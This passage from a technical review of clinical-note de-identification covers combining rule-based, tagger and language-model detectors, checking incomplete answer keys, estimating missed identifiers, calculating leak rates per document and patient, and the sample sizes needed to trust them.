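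Older rule-based tools also did well. On the nursing notes, deid with its customized lists missed 24 identifiers, and its recall was not clearly different from that of the recall-first stack. Philter, another rule-based tool, flagged at least part of 99.4% of the identifiers in the discharge summaries, more than any of Burkin's stacks. However, it covered only 83% of the identifying characters, so it often left part of an identifier behind.

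### Letting the model veto removals

Adding a detector to a union cannot lower recall, because the scrubber still removes everything the other detectors marked. A veto lets a later step cancel a removal, which may improve precision but cannot raise recall. Burkin tested a veto by showing the language model each marked span in its note and asking whether the span was really an identifier, with instructions to keep it marked if unsure.

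When the model judged its own findings, recall fell by 24.6 points, to 71.1%, because it rejected more than 200 of the 844 identifiers after correctly listing them. Precision rose by only 3.3 points. The model was reading the same note again, so the second question added no information but gave it another chance to make a mistake about every identifier. Burkin concludes that a model is a poor judge of its own findings, though his test does not show why it rejected so many. Perhaps a short surname or a ward's nickname looks harmless when the model is asked about it alone. The model also rejected real hospital and unit names when it judged the tagger's findings.

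A limited veto worked much better. Burkin let the language model reject a span only if the tagger alone had marked it and it was not a place or an organization. On the tuning notes, this lost 2 identifiers and raised precision by 11.9 points. On the held-out notes, the stack with this veto missed 16 identifiers instead of 10, and its precision was 70.5% instead of 54.3%. A hospital that needs usable text might reasonably accept the six additional missed identifiers if the data will stay in a secure environment.

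### Stopping when a detector fails

A detector returns no spans both when it crashes and when a note contains no identifiers. If the scrubber treats these cases alike, it will release a partly cleaned note as if it were finished. On Burkin's tuning notes, continuing with only the tagger after the language model failed would have left about 110 identifiers in the text instead of 11.

DeidSharp therefore returns no output for a note if any detector reports an error. If the language model's list reaches the output limit, the software splits the passage in half and queries the model again. If the answer still does not fit, it also returns no output. A final check is meant to block any note that still contains an identifier from the patient's record, though Burkin could not test this without records. The detectors report only positions and categories, so the error logs do not contain patients'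 names.

Failing closed means someone has to deal with the rejected notes. If long notes fail more often, leaving them out will bias the dataset towards patients with simpler histories. Failing closed also doesn't catch a detector that runs without an error but finds very little, for instance because someone loaded the wrong model. A sudden drop in the number of detected spans per note would be a useful warning.

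### Whether repeated passes help

The clearest gain from running a scrubber twice comes from *NLP-based removal of personally identifiable information from Hungarian electronic health records* by Berzi, Berényi and colleagues (2025). They trained a tagger on more than 15,000 documents from the University of Debrecen. Of the 12,472 identifiers in their validation set, 147 remained after one pass and 41, or 0.33%, after a second. Both passes used the same tagger, but the second ran on text in which a marker had replaced each identifier already found. They link the second pass's success to the spelling and grammar mistakes in the notes. Most of what remained was parts of identifiers, such as single forenames.

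This improvement is cheap because the tagger costs about 1.2 cents per million tokens on ordinary processors. However, Berzi and colleagues do not report how much harmless text the second pass removed, and the notes came from the hospital where they had trained the tagger.

Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern with a small language model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. Their system, RedactOR, divides each note into fixed-size chunks, masks the identifiers it has found and prompts the model to search again. All-or-nothing recall rose for most types of identifier, with the largest gains on the second pass and little improvement after the third.

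Palacios and colleagues got a less encouraging result with stronger models. They tried 14 arrangements with several stages or several models, including a second search for missed identifiers, an auditor that restored wrongly removed text, and a vote among three models. None had a higher F1 than a single pass by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a well-developed prompt. Results were especially unstable when the model rewrote the note a second time. Three runs of one such arrangement on the 100 notes made between 532 and 1,524 wrong removals, and some outputs were commentary or shortened versions of the note. Requiring a structured list in the second pass solved that problem.

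The team attributes the difference from RedactOR to input length. Its models read each note whole, so a second pass had no new information, whereas RedactOR's model saw one chunk at a time. The strength of the first pass probably matters too, since a small model leaves more for a second pass to find. But F1 gives leaks and wrong removals equal weight, so recall can improve while F1 stays the same. The vote among three models had 98.6% recall, against 98.1% for the single pass. It caught about nine more of the 1,758 identifiers, but it needed three calls per note instead of one and had slightly lower precision. The comparison used only ten notes, which the team had picked because the models and the answer key disagreed most about them.

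A second pass is therefore worth trying if the detector is a cheap tagger or a small model, provided that the pass can remove more text but not restore any. If the detector is a strong model that has already read the whole note, the money would probably be better spent on a different kind of detector.

### Choosing a combination

The choice also depends on where the text may go. Hosted models need no local hardware or training data, but data use agreements and hospital policies often forbid sending notes to them. The Texas team used Amazon's cloud service under a contract that barred Amazon from keeping the notes or training on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost just under one cent per note, or about $9,000 for a million. A million notes of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $12 at the Hungarian tagger's rate, but a hospital would first have to pay people to label thousands of documents.

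The results in the table come from different notes and scoring rules, so the rows for different hospitals do not form a ranking. A hospital should test its choice on a sample of its own notes. Record matching appears in the first three rows because it needs little computation and targets the patient's own identifiers, but the nursing-note results do not include any benefit from it.

| Main aim | Computing available | May text leave the site? | Suggested combination | Measured result |
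|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest leaks | One 16 GB graphics card | No | Union of patterns, record matching, tagger and local language model | Nursing notes: 98.9% recall, 54% precision |
| Few leaks with less damage | One 16 GB graphics card | No | The same union, with a veto over the tagger's spans but never over places or organizations | Nursing notes: 98.2% recall, 71% precision |
| Preserving clinical text | One 16 GB graphics card | No | Patterns, record matching and local language model | Nursing notes: 96.5% recall, 83% precision |
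| Cheap processing of a large archive | Ordinary processors | No | Tagger trained on the hospital's own notes, run twice | Debrecen: 99.7% of identifiers removed, precision after the second pass not reported |
| Starting without labeled notes | Ordinary processors | No | Rule-based tool with lists of local names and places | Nursing notes: 97.3% recall, 73% precision, with lists made for those notes |
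| Starting quickly without local hardware | Hosted service | Yes, under contract | One pass by a strong language model that returns a list | Texas: 96.0% recall, 88% precision, with a model that rewrote the notes |

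## Checking the answer key

A hospital that tests a scrubber on its own notes needs annotators to create a gold standard by marking the identifiers, and they will miss some. If the scrubber misses the same ones, the test doesn't count them as leaks. Suppose a sample contains 1,000 identifiers and the annotators mark 950. The scrubber removes 931 of those, so its measured recall is 98%. It also removes 10 of the 50 unmarked identifiers, but these removals count as false positives and lower its measured precision. The other 40 stay in the text unnoticed. True recall is 941 out of 1,000, or 94%, and the notes contain 59 leaks instead of the 19 measured in the test.

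An incomplete key can inflate the recall figure because identifiers that people overlook are often difficult for software to find too. The error would be small if scrubbers found unmarked identifiers as often as marked ones.

### The Texas Children's Hospital study

For their August 2026 study, Palacios and colleagues drew 100 notes at random from the hospital's pediatric oncology service. Three annotators marked 5,322 identifiers, mostly dates and names. Their training covered Safe Harbor's 18 categories and identifiers specific to the hospital, such as its abbreviations. The annotators settled questions by consensus instead of marking the notes independently, so there is no figure for how well they agreed.

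The team then ran eight language models from six developers on the notes, along with two dedicated systems, Stanford's TiDE and a tagger called OpenMed PII. Measured against this key, TiDE found 76% of the identifiers and OpenMed PII found 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the best balance of recall and precision, found 96% and missed 211. Sixty-one of the missed identifiers were local: 38 institution abbreviations (such as "TCH"), 15 building or facility names (such as Mark Wallace Tower), and 8 department or clinic codes. The prompt had listed only Safe Harbor's categories, and "TCH" looks much like a medical abbreviation.

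When the team named four kinds of local identifier in the prompt, Sonnet caught 48 of the 61. Overall recall rose from 95.8% to 97.5%, but precision fell from 88.1% to 80.7%. With a third prompt that also listed things to leave alone, such as laboratory values and drug doses, recall was 96.9% and precision was 82.9%. The team wrote these additions after studying errors on the same 100 notes, so the gain on new notes would probably be smaller.

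Some of the models' apparent mistakes were correct removals. Across the 100 notes, the models had removed 414 likely identifiers that were missing from the key. The team picked the ten notes where the models and the key disagreed most, and an expert reviewed 49 of the removals in context. These covered 22 different terms, and all 49 were true identifiers. The identifiers missing from the key included hospital abbreviations, campus names and operating room codes. The team then marked the 22 terms wherever they occurred in the ten notes, which added 227 identifiers to the 1,531 already in the key.

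On these ten notes, Sonnet's recall with the original prompt was 97.2% against the old key and 84.7% against the corrected one. Both percentages work out to roughly 1,490 identifiers caught, so Sonnet removed almost none of the 227 that the annotators had overlooked. The original prompt had the highest F1 against the old key but did worse than the longer prompts against the corrected one.

Palacios and colleagues acknowledge three biases in the correction. They chose the notes with the largest disagreements, which contain unusually many local identifiers, so the drop of 12.5 points is not an estimate for all 100 notes. They added only the 22 terms that had come up, so the corrected key may still be incomplete. The candidate terms also came from the models being scored, which favors those models. The third prompt caught 222 of the 227 added identifiers, but a term that every model missed could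 not have become a candidate.

The 49 reviewed removals are also weak evidence about the other 365, because they came from selected notes. If all 414 were real identifiers, the original key would have lacked at least 7% of the identifiers. Some of these omissions are more dangerous than others. In a dataset published under the hospital's name, "TCH" reveals nothing new, but a clinic code could still narrow the search for a patient.

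The problem also occurs outside Texas. When Aghakasiri and colleagues reviewed removals that had been counted as errors, they needed a separate category for patient identifiers that the software had correctly removed but the annotators had missed.

### How much people miss

Estimates of human recall vary widely. The table gives the share of identifiers that readers found in four sets of documents.

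| Documents | One reader | Several readers combined |
|---|---|---|
| US nursing notes | 81% on average (range 63% to 94%) | Two: 94%; three: 98% |
| US sample documents for training transcribers | 66% | Seven: 92% |
| Australian pathology reports | 94% and 98% | Not reported |
| Oxford radiology and tissue reports | 98.6% | Not reported |

The nursing notes are the PhysioNet set that Burkin used. Their figures come from *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records*, for which three clinicians marked the notes independently. *Evaluating the effects of machine pre-annotation and an interactive annotation interface* (South, Mowery and colleagues, 2014) reports the figures for the sample documents. Its readers were still in training and had to choose the right category for each item, which partly explains the low recall. Combining the marks of all seven readers also lowered precision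 from 82% to 61%.

The Australian figures come from *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification* (Jonnagaddala, Chen and colleagues, 2021) and apply to two annotators working independently. Kuo and colleagues compared one clinician with another, while the other three studies compared readers with a final key based largely on the readers' own marks. In all four, the total excludes any identifier that nobody noticed, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower.

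Every disagreement in Oxford arose because one clinician had missed a word that everyone agreed was an identifier once it was pointed out. A second reader is a good way to catch such lapses. The Texas omissions look different, since the annotators must have seen "TCH" many times and apparently did not consider it an identifier. A second reader who shared that view would also leave it unmarked.

### Building a more complete key

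*Patient Privacy in the Era of Big Data* recommends that the hospital's own sample be random, marked by people and separate from any notes used for training. A simple random draw may contain very few documents of the rarer types, so it is better to divide the batch into strata, such as discharge summaries, referral letters and nursing notes, and draw at random from each. South and colleagues stratified their sample by document type and length, but the Texas team did not stratify. If rare types make up a larger share of the sample than of the batch, the overall score must give them correspondingly less weight. The number of notes needed depends on how small a leak rate the hospital wants to detect.

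Annotators need written definitions of what to mark. Browne, Kayaalp and colleagues, in *The Challenges of Creating a Gold Standard for De-identification Research*, describe marking 21,849 records for the US National Library of Medicine. They had to decide whether "Christmas" is a date and whether the "Q" in "John Q. Public" matters. At first they marked each address as a single unit. This made it hard to distinguish a scrubber that left "Baltimore" in the text, which breaks the rules, from one that left "Maryland", which does not. They later marked the parts of each address separately. Loose definitions also make annotators inconsistent. In *De-identifying Swedish clinical text* (2010), three annotators given deliberately loose definitions reached an average F1 agreement of only 0.65.

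Two people should then mark every note without seeing each other's work. Jonnagaddala and colleagues compared three methods on 700 reports each and found this one the slowest. Independent marking took 55 hours, including the time to resolve conflicts. It took 37 hours when one annotator checked the other's marks, and 28 hours when both started from the output of deid, the dictionary tool.

Jonnagaddala and colleagues recommend having one annotator check the other's marks, because this was faster than independent marking and produced higher agreement (95.6% against 93.4%). But people who can see a colleague's marks will agree with more of them. The checker's recall was 100%, which mainly reflects how closely the final key followed the checker's own decisions. Resolving conflicts made independent marking slow, but those conflicts show what each annotator overlooked. For a key that will help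 decide whether to release patients' records, the extra 18 hours seem worthwhile.

The team should measure agreement on the marked identifiers rather than on all words, because most words are obviously harmless. *Protected Health Information filter (Philter)* (2020) reports that two annotators agreed on more than 99.99% of words. But for every 500 notes, the second-pass annotator marked an average of 39 more words as identifying and unmarked 21 others.

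Next, a third person settles the disagreements, and a program searches for anything that both readers missed. The nursing notes went through an early version of this process. After the three clinicians had finished, the team ran a highly sensitive program to find more identifiers, and a fourth clinician reviewed all the results. A language model can now do this search, with a prompt that names the hospital's buildings, abbreviations and number formats. It should be a different model from the one in the scrubber, preferably from another developer, and a person should judge each suspected identifier without knowing which system flagged it.

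Changing models reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't eliminate it. In Texas, the four best models came from three developers, and 20% of their misses were common to all four. Most of these shared misses were partial dates and local identifiers. Burkin mentions methods that don't need an answer key as a response to incomplete gold standards, but the same overlap limits them. For example, if models vote on what counts as an identifier, the vote can't catch one that they all miss.

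Corrections can also bias an answer key in favour of one scrubber. Browne and colleagues corrected their key using errors they found during evaluation, once annotators had reviewed them. This adds identifiers that the scrubber caught and the annotators missed, but not those that both missed. Each addition raises the scrubber's score, so a fair comparison between two scrubbers needs a search for missed identifiers that does not depend on the output of either.

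### Why annotators should not see a model's marks first

Many teams save time by having software mark identifiers in the notes before people read them. SHIELD's annotators started from a language model's marks, and *A textual dataset of de-identified health records in Spanish and Catalan* describes a similar process, in which models suggested identifiers and learned from the corrected documents. An earlier i2b2 corpus, from 2006, also went through a de-identification system before three annotators reviewed the notes in turn.

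Annotators may concentrate on the words a model has highlighted and skim the rest. Suppose the model highlights every date but not "West Campus". A tired annotator confirms the dates and overlooks the campus name, so it never enters the answer key. A related model later used as the scrubber is likely to miss the name too, but its measured recall will still be perfect if it removes every date.

South and colleagues tested the effect of such suggestions in a controlled experiment with seven annotators. Each marked seven batches of documents with suggestions from a de-identification system and eight without. The experimental interface also had a feature for marking repeated items, but the annotators rarely used it. Their average F1 was 81% with the suggestions and 84% without, and they were no faster with them.

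However, this is weak evidence about shared blind spots. The system came from another hospital network, and 67% of its suggestions were wrong, so the annotators had good reason to distrust it. Precision fell from 91% to 81%, while recall fell only from 82% to 80%. A good model might instead add few wrong marks but make annotators less alert to what it missed. South and colleagues warn that annotators may trust highly precise suggestions too much. A hospital can avoid this problem by letting the model search for omissions only after the annotators have finished.

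### Estimating what both readers missed

Independent marking also makes it possible to estimate how many identifiers both readers missed. The method comes from counting animals. Petersen used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord (Webster and Kemp, 2012, *Estimating Omissions from Searches*).

Suppose reader A finds 900 identifiers, reader B finds 800, and 750 are common to both. B found 750 of A's 900, or five-sixths. If B found the same share of all the identifiers, then B's 800 are five-sixths of the total, which must be 960. In general:

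estimated total = (A's count × B's count) ÷ number in common = (900 × 800) ÷ 750 = 960

Together the readers saw 900 + 800 − 750 = 950 different identifiers, so an estimated 10 remain unseen. A more exact formula from Webster and Kemp gives 10.3, with a standard deviation of 3.6. Even if the assumptions hold, the real number could easily be 5 or 15.

The most important assumption is that all identifiers are equally easy to find. Suppose the notes contain 60 more identifiers, all local abbreviations that both readers mistake for medical shorthand. None of the three counts changes, so the estimate is still 960, but the true total is 1,020. If the scrubber removes 940 of the 950 identifiers in the key and none of the others, its recall is 98.9% measured against the key, 97.9% against the two-reader estimate, and 92.2% against the true total.

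Less extreme differences in difficulty have the same effect, because the identifiers that A finds are mostly easy ones, and B finds a larger share of those than of the whole set. In the nursing notes, one clinician found 81% of the identifiers on average and two together found 94%, so two typical clinicians would both have found about 68%. From these figures, the formula would give a total of about 96.5% of its actual size, implying that the pair missed about 2.5% of the identifiers, when they missed 6% according to the final key.

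The estimate is almost useless when both readers work from the same draft. *Morpheus* (2026), an evaluation of a scrubber for Greek clinical notes, reports two annotation sets with 7,966 and 7,943 marks, of which 7,939 were identical. From these counts, the formula gives an estimate of about 0.01 identifiers missed by both reviewers. But the paper calls these "corrected" sets, which suggests that the reviewers may have edited the same initial marks. If so, they could agree almost perfectly and still both miss identifiers that the initial marks left out.

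The estimate is therefore likely a minimum. It can be too high if the readers have different strengths, for example if one is good at finding names and the other at finding record numbers, but shared difficulties, which make it too low, are probably more common. If the estimate of unseen identifiers is already high, the notes need another reader. A low estimate is reassuring only about the kinds of identifiers the readers knew to look for.

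### Planting identifiers

Another way to check the annotators is to plant invented names, dates and numbers in some of the notes before annotation begins, and keep a list of them. If the annotators mark 190 of 200 planted items, their recall on those items is 95%. Unlike the figures in the table above, this recall figure does not depend on a key that the annotators helped to make.

The nursing-note corpus also contains planted identifiers, but they were added for a slightly different reason, to give the software a harder test. Ninety-nine randomly selected notes received 211 identifiers, along with difficult phrases such as "Wilson's disease". Twenty of the identifiers were patients' names, which raised the number in the whole corpus from 34 to 54. Planting is especially useful for rare categories like patients' names, which were too few to score in the Oxford test.

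The result applies only to identifiers like the planted ones. A neatly typed "Susan Miller" is easier to find than "kowalcyzk", so a fair test needs misspellings, nicknames and unusual formats in roughly the proportions found in real notes. Readers may also notice a planted name because it doesn't fit the rest of the record. Above all, people can plant only the kinds of identifiers they think of. If the person planting them also considers "TCH" harmless shorthand, the annotators could find every planted item and still miss all the hospital's abbreviations.

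Planting identifiers also doesn't show how many real identifiers the notes contain. The key for Burkin's discharge summaries, for example, contains only the identifiers that he inserted. If the hospital's original de-identification had missed a real name, that name would be in the text but not in the key. Removing it would lower a scrubber's measured precision, while leaving it in would not affect the score.

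## Calculating the leak rate and the sample needed to trust it

Even with a complete answer key, recall doesn't show how many patients are exposed, because it is measured per identifier and each patient's notes contain many. Suppose every note has 20 identifiers and a scrubber has a 99% chance of catching each one, independently. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.99^20, or about 82%, so about 18% of notes contain at least one leak. A million such notes would contain about 200,000 leaked identifiers, spread over roughly 182,000 notes.

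In practice, misses tend to cluster. A scrubber that misses a nickname once will probably miss it again later in the same note. Clustering leaves the total at 200,000 misses but reduces the number of notes that leak. If the misses came in groups of five, 40,000 notes would leak. If the scrubber missed every identifier in some notes and none in the rest, only 10,000 would leak, but each of those would still contain the patient's name, birth date and telephone number. So at 99% recall, anywhere from 1% to 20% of notes could leak.

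The share of patients with a leak is higher still when patients have several notes. If each patient had ten notes and misses were independent, 87% of patients would have at least one leak.

### Two measured leak rates

*Deidentifying 700mm Patient Notes*, by Mico and Taiyab, describes a test at Providence, a US health system with 52 hospitals. The team scrubbed a random sample of 683 notes, stratified by sex, race and location, using two trained taggers and a set of patterns. The scrubber caught 98% of the 4,537 identifiers and missed 106. Before scrubbing, 75% of the notes contained an identifier, and afterwards 13% still did. If the sample is representative of Providence's 700 million notes, about 90 million would still contain one after scrubbing. The misses showed little clustering, since independent misses would have left identifiers in about 14% of the notes, close to the observed 13%.

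*Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks* (Meldau, Bista and colleagues, 2024) shows the opposite combination in data from the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected side effects from medicines. The tagger caught only 87% of the 179 words and initials that belonged to people's names. But only 71 of the 5,042 test reports contained a name, and 13 of them leaked, which is 18% of the reports with names but 0.26% of all reports. The 24 misses were also clustered, since independent misses would have affected about 20 reports.

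Providence's scrubber thus had much higher recall but left identifiers in a far larger share of its documents. The comparison is a little unfair because Providence also counted dates and numbers. Even counting only patients' names, 8.5% of the Providence notes leaked, about 30 times the Yellow Card rate.

### A formula for leaks per document

*Measuring Risk and Information Preservation* (Hirschman and Aberdeen, 2010) points out that recall and precision, which come from information extraction research, do not show how good a scrubber needs to be. *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification* (Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) offers a way to calculate that risk. It assumes one document per patient, so a hospital with many notes per patient should combine each patient's notes before applying it.

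For direct identifiers, the framework uses all-or-nothing recall, which counts a document as a failure if the scrubber misses even one mention of a surname. Scaiano and colleagues give the example of 100 documents with 250 mentions of patients' surnames. A scrubber that catches 230 has a recall of 0.92. If the 20 missed mentions are in 20 different documents, all-or-nothing recall is 0.80, and 20% of patients are exposed, not the 8% you would infer from ordinary recall.

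The gap can be much larger with several types of identifier. Scaiano and colleagues ran a rule-based scrubber on the 2006 i2b2 notes:

| Identifiers | Ordinary recall | All-or-nothing recall |
|---|---|---|
| Record and other ID numbers | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Names | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| All direct identifiers | 0.80 | 0.19 |

About four in five documents with a direct identifier leaked at least one. Ordinary recall barely changes between the rows because it is an average, but each added identifier type gives a document another chance to leak. The difference between the two columns is more useful than the 0.19 itself, which is a poor guide to how a modern system would perform because the scrubber is old and the invented names in these notes are unrealistic.

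To combine the types into one leak rate, the framework needs two numbers for each type *i*. The weight wᵢ is the share of documents that contain the type, and rᵢ is its all-or-nothing recall. A document leaks type *i* with probability wᵢ(1 − rᵢ), and the probability that it leaks at least one direct identifier is

1 − ∏(1 − wᵢ(1 − rᵢ))

where ∏ means multiplying the terms for all the types together. The table works through an invented example.

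| Type | Share of documents (w) | All-or-nothing recall (r) | Probability of a leak, w(1 − r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.018 |
| Record numbers | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.003 |
| Telephone numbers | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.010 |

The result is 1 − (0.982 × 0.997 × 0.990), about 3.1%, or roughly 31,000 documents in a million. Telephone numbers cause more than three times as many leaks as record numbers, even though they appear in fewer documents. The multiplication assumes that the types leak independently. If the same documents tended to leak all three, the true rate would be lower, but it could not fall below the 1.8% for names alone.

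Ordinary recall is easy to mistake for the all-or-nothing recall this formula needs. Suppose 0.98 were the ordinary recall for names and each document mentioned a name five times. If misses were independent, all-or-nothing recall would be 0.98 to the power of 5, or 0.90, and the overall leak rate would be 9.8% instead of 3.1%. A later risk model that Ford and colleagues built on this framework bases its leak probability on published recall scores of 0.97 to 0.99. That implies a leak probability of 1% to 3%, but a note with 20 identifiers would have a leak probability of 18% to 46% if misses were independent.

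### Quasi-identifiers

A leaked town or date seldom identifies anyone by itself, so Scaiano and colleagues assume that identifying someone takes at least two different quasi-identifiers leaked from the same document. They chose two because a birth date and a postal code together are unique for nearly everyone in Canada and the Netherlands and for most people in the United States.

The calculation starts with r, the ordinary recall for all quasi-identifiers, and m, the average number of times a document mentions each value. A value leaks if the scrubber misses any of its mentions, which has probability 1 − rᵐ. If a document contains n different values, the number that leak follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a weighted coin. The risk is the probability that two or more leak. For example, if recall is 0.95 and each document has six values mentioned twice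 each, each value leaks with probability 0.0975, and at least two leak in about 11% of documents.

On the i2b2 notes, the formula gave 0.467, while the observed share of documents with at least two leaks was 0.370. Scaiano and colleagues take this as evidence that the formula is conservative. Clustering probably explains part of the difference, since a scrubber that recognizes a date format once will usually recognize it every time. Scaiano and colleagues still treated repeated mentions as independent because the wording can vary. A note might refer to one hospital as "The Ottawa Hospital", "TOH" and "the general hospital in Ottawa", and a scrubber could catch the full name but miss the abbreviation.

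The two-leak rule is cruder than the rest of the framework. It gives two leaked appointment dates the same weight as a birth date and a postal code. It also leaves out identifying facts that nobody marked as quasi-identifiers, so Marian Kowalczyk's occupation, triplets and rare disease would add nothing to her calculated risk. Scaiano and colleagues acknowledge that a single quasi-identifier may be enough to identify a patient with a very rare disease.

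### How many leaks identify someone

For direct identifiers, the framework cautiously assumes that any leak identifies the patient. In the Yellow Card study, a single expert read the 13 reports with leaks and judged that one contained a direct identifier and two others contained a name that could identify someone when combined with the rest of the report. The other ten leaks were mostly harmless fragments such as initials, and three of them may not have been names at all. The expert was also one of the paper's authors, and others might judge the leaks differently. Still, these judgements suggest that the all-or-nothing leak rate can be several times the rate of identifying leaks.

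Scaiano and colleagues also tested the framework on 120 documents from the University of Michigan. Ordinary recall was 0.976 for direct identifiers and 0.876 for quasi-identifiers, yet the calculated re-identification risks were only 0.7% and 0.2%. These low figures also depend on the chance that an attacker could tell a real name from the invented ones around it and the chance that anyone would try. Both factors are assumptions about people, not measurements of the scrubber. A hospital should therefore report the leak rate separately, before multiplying by either factor or comparing the result with a threshold such as 0.09. Four of the eight authors had a financial interest in Privacy Analytics, a company that sells de-identification software.

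### Exact confidence bounds

All these rates are estimated from samples. Scaiano and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals with the normal distribution, a common approximation that is inaccurate when misses are very rare. Only 10 of the Michigan documents contained a street name. If a scrubber caught the street names in all 10, the approximation would give an interval of zero width, as if recall were certainly 100%. An exact calculation gives a lower bound of only 74%.

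The exact method finds the lowest recall that would still produce the observed result reasonably often. If true recall were 99%, the chance of no misses among n independent identifiers would be 0.99 to the power of n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A test with 299 identifiers and no misses therefore supports the claim that recall is at least 99%, with one-sided 95% confidence, meaning that the claim sets only a lower limit. Supporting a recall of at least 99.9% takes 2,995 identifiers with no misses. As a shortcut, after n successes and no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n.

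A few misses do not ruin the test, but they raise the number of identifiers it needs.

| Misses found | Identifiers needed to support 99% recall | Identifiers needed to support 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 5 | 1,049 | about 10,510 |

The hospital has to choose the sample size and the permitted number of misses before the test. If it keeps adding notes until the result looks good enough, the 95% confidence level no longer holds. It should also choose a sample well above the minimum, because a good scrubber will often fail a test on a small sample. A scrubber with a true recall of 99.5% would find all 299 identifiers in a minimum-size sample only 22% of the time. With 1,049 identifiers and five misses allowed, it would pass 57% of the time.

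Providence chose its sample of 683 notes using a standard formula for estimating a share of about 80% to within three percentage points. That is enough to establish that roughly one note in eight leaked, but far too few to show that a better scrubber leaked in fewer than one note per thousand. Showing that would take about 3,000 notes without a leak.

### Correlation within patients

The table counts each identifier as a separate test of the scrubber. But twenty mentions of one unusual surname are closer to a single test, because the scrubber may well catch all of them or none.

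Survey statisticians handle this by multiplying the sample size by the design effect, which is roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of identifiers per patient, and ρ is the correlation between misses within a patient. ρ ranges from 0 if the misses are unrelated to 1 if each patient's identifiers are all caught or all missed together. The table shows the effect on the 299-identifier test when each patient has 20 identifiers.

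| Correlation (ρ) | Design effect | Identifiers needed | Patients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 299 | 15 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | about 870 | 44 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | about 3,140 | 157 |
| 1 | 20 | 5,980 | 299 |

For 99.9% recall, all these numbers are about ten times as large. When misses are rare, the formula is only approximate, and a hospital won't know ρ until it has seen some misses. The last row is the safest to plan for, which amounts to counting patients instead of identifiers.

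Burkin's held-out nursing notes, for example, contained 889 identifiers from only about 80 patients. If the 10 misses were independent, they would support a recall of at least 98.1%. With a correlation of 0.1 between misses in the same patient's notes, that figure drops to about 97.6%.

Taking one note from each patient reduces the correlation but cannot show how often a leak occurs somewhere in a patient's whole record. To measure that, the hospital needs to check every note for a random sample of patients. Leaks can also be correlated across patients. If one clinic's letter template contains a telephone number that the scrubber cannot detect, every letter from that clinic leaks it, so the sample should cover many clinics.

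### Reading the released notes

A hospital can also skip the answer key and check a random sample of scrubbed notes for anything that should have been removed. This directly measures the share of notes that leak, without using weights or assuming that types are independent. It also tests the output of the production run, so it can catch failures that did not occur in the earlier test.

If readers find no leaks in 3,000 random notes, the true leak rate could still be almost 0.1%, so up to about 1,000 notes in a million may contain one. A gold standard with 3,000 identifiers and no misses is much weaker evidence, but at 20 identifiers per note it requires only 150 notes. It supports a recall of 99.9%, which would still allow about 20,000 leaking notes in a million if misses are independent.

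*Balancing Privacy Protection and Reproducible Entity Extraction in Real-World Data* (Mochizuki, Ikeda and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of check on cancer records from two Japanese hospitals. The scrubber first replaces every character with an asterisk, then restores dates, words on a list of safe expressions and terms that a language model has labeled as clinical. A name the model doesn't label stays hidden unless it matches a word on the safe list. Reviewers read 400 of the resulting texts and found no apparent direct identifiers. This is promising for a cautious design, but a clean sample of 400 can only bound the leak rate at about 0.75%, or some 290 of the 38,841 documents in the study's main analysis.

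Readers also miss some leaks. If a reader notices 81% of them, the average for a single clinician on the nursing notes, a sample of 3,000 notes with no leaks found is consistent with up to about 1,230 leaking notes in a million, instead of 1,000. The real figure is probably higher, because the identifiers left after scrubbing are the difficult ones and a reader who has seen hundreds of clean notes is likely to be less alert. Planting leaks in the sample would measure how many the reader catches. Showing the original beside the scrubbed version also helps, especially if the scrubber inserts realistic surrogates, which a reader could not otherwise tell from real names.

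A gold standard can miss identifiers, as the Texas study showed. Dorémus and colleagues found omissions in Bordeaux too, where their models detected identifiers in 65 of the 2,066 notes that annotators had marked as containing none. But recall by type still has to come from a gold standard, because nothing else shows how many identifiers of each type the scrubber had to find.

Software can check far more notes than people can read. *A certified de-identification system for all clinical text documents for information extraction* (Radhakrishnan, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) describes how the University of California, San Francisco, hired a data forensics company, ArcherHall, to audit notes scrubbed with Philter. In each round, ArcherHall searched a new set of 2 million scrubbed notes for more than 70 million identifiers from the hospital's databases, then checked the matches by hand. The developers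 used the confirmed leaks to improve the scrubber before the next round, fixing rare errors such as names typed directly after a string of digits. After five rounds, ArcherHall certified that no identifying information remained.

That conclusion is stronger than the method can support. The search could find only values in the hospital's databases, so it would miss the same kinds of identifiers as record matching. The improved scrubber also relies partly on a list of patients' details from one of those databases, so both the scrubber and the audit could miss an identifier that isn't in that database.

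The three checks complement each other:

| Check | What it measures | What it misses | If it finds no leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring 3,000 identifiers against a gold standard | Recall, overall and by type | Identifiers missing from the key | Recall is at least 99.9% |
| Reading 3,000 released notes | Share of notes with a leak | Leaks that readers do not recognize | At most about 1,000 leaking notes in a million |
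| Searching 2 million released notes for known identifiers | Copies of values in the database | Misspellings, nicknames and people not in the database | At most about 1.5 notes in a million with such a copy |

The bounds in the last column assume random samples and independent units, so correlation weakens them too.

### Separate results for types of identifier and note

As on the SHIELD benchmark, the overall figure at Providence hides a weak category, because 83% of the identifiers were dates. Recall was about 99% for dates and 87% for patients' names, which made up 11% of the identifiers but 63% of the leaks. Of the notes that contained a patient's name, 21% still contained one after scrubbing.

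Evaluations should also report results separately for each kind of note. Hirschman and Aberdeen observe that a laboratory report will probably contain very few identifiers and a social worker's note many more. A scrubber tested mainly on laboratory reports could therefore appear to leak rarely and still expose many of the patients who see a social worker. Xiao, Pollard and colleagues (2023), in *In the Name of Fairness*, tested nine de-identification tools on hospital discharge records and found lower recall in long notes and in notes with many different names. Two of the hardest records had names scattered through long lists of medication, where the surrounding words gave little sign that they were names.

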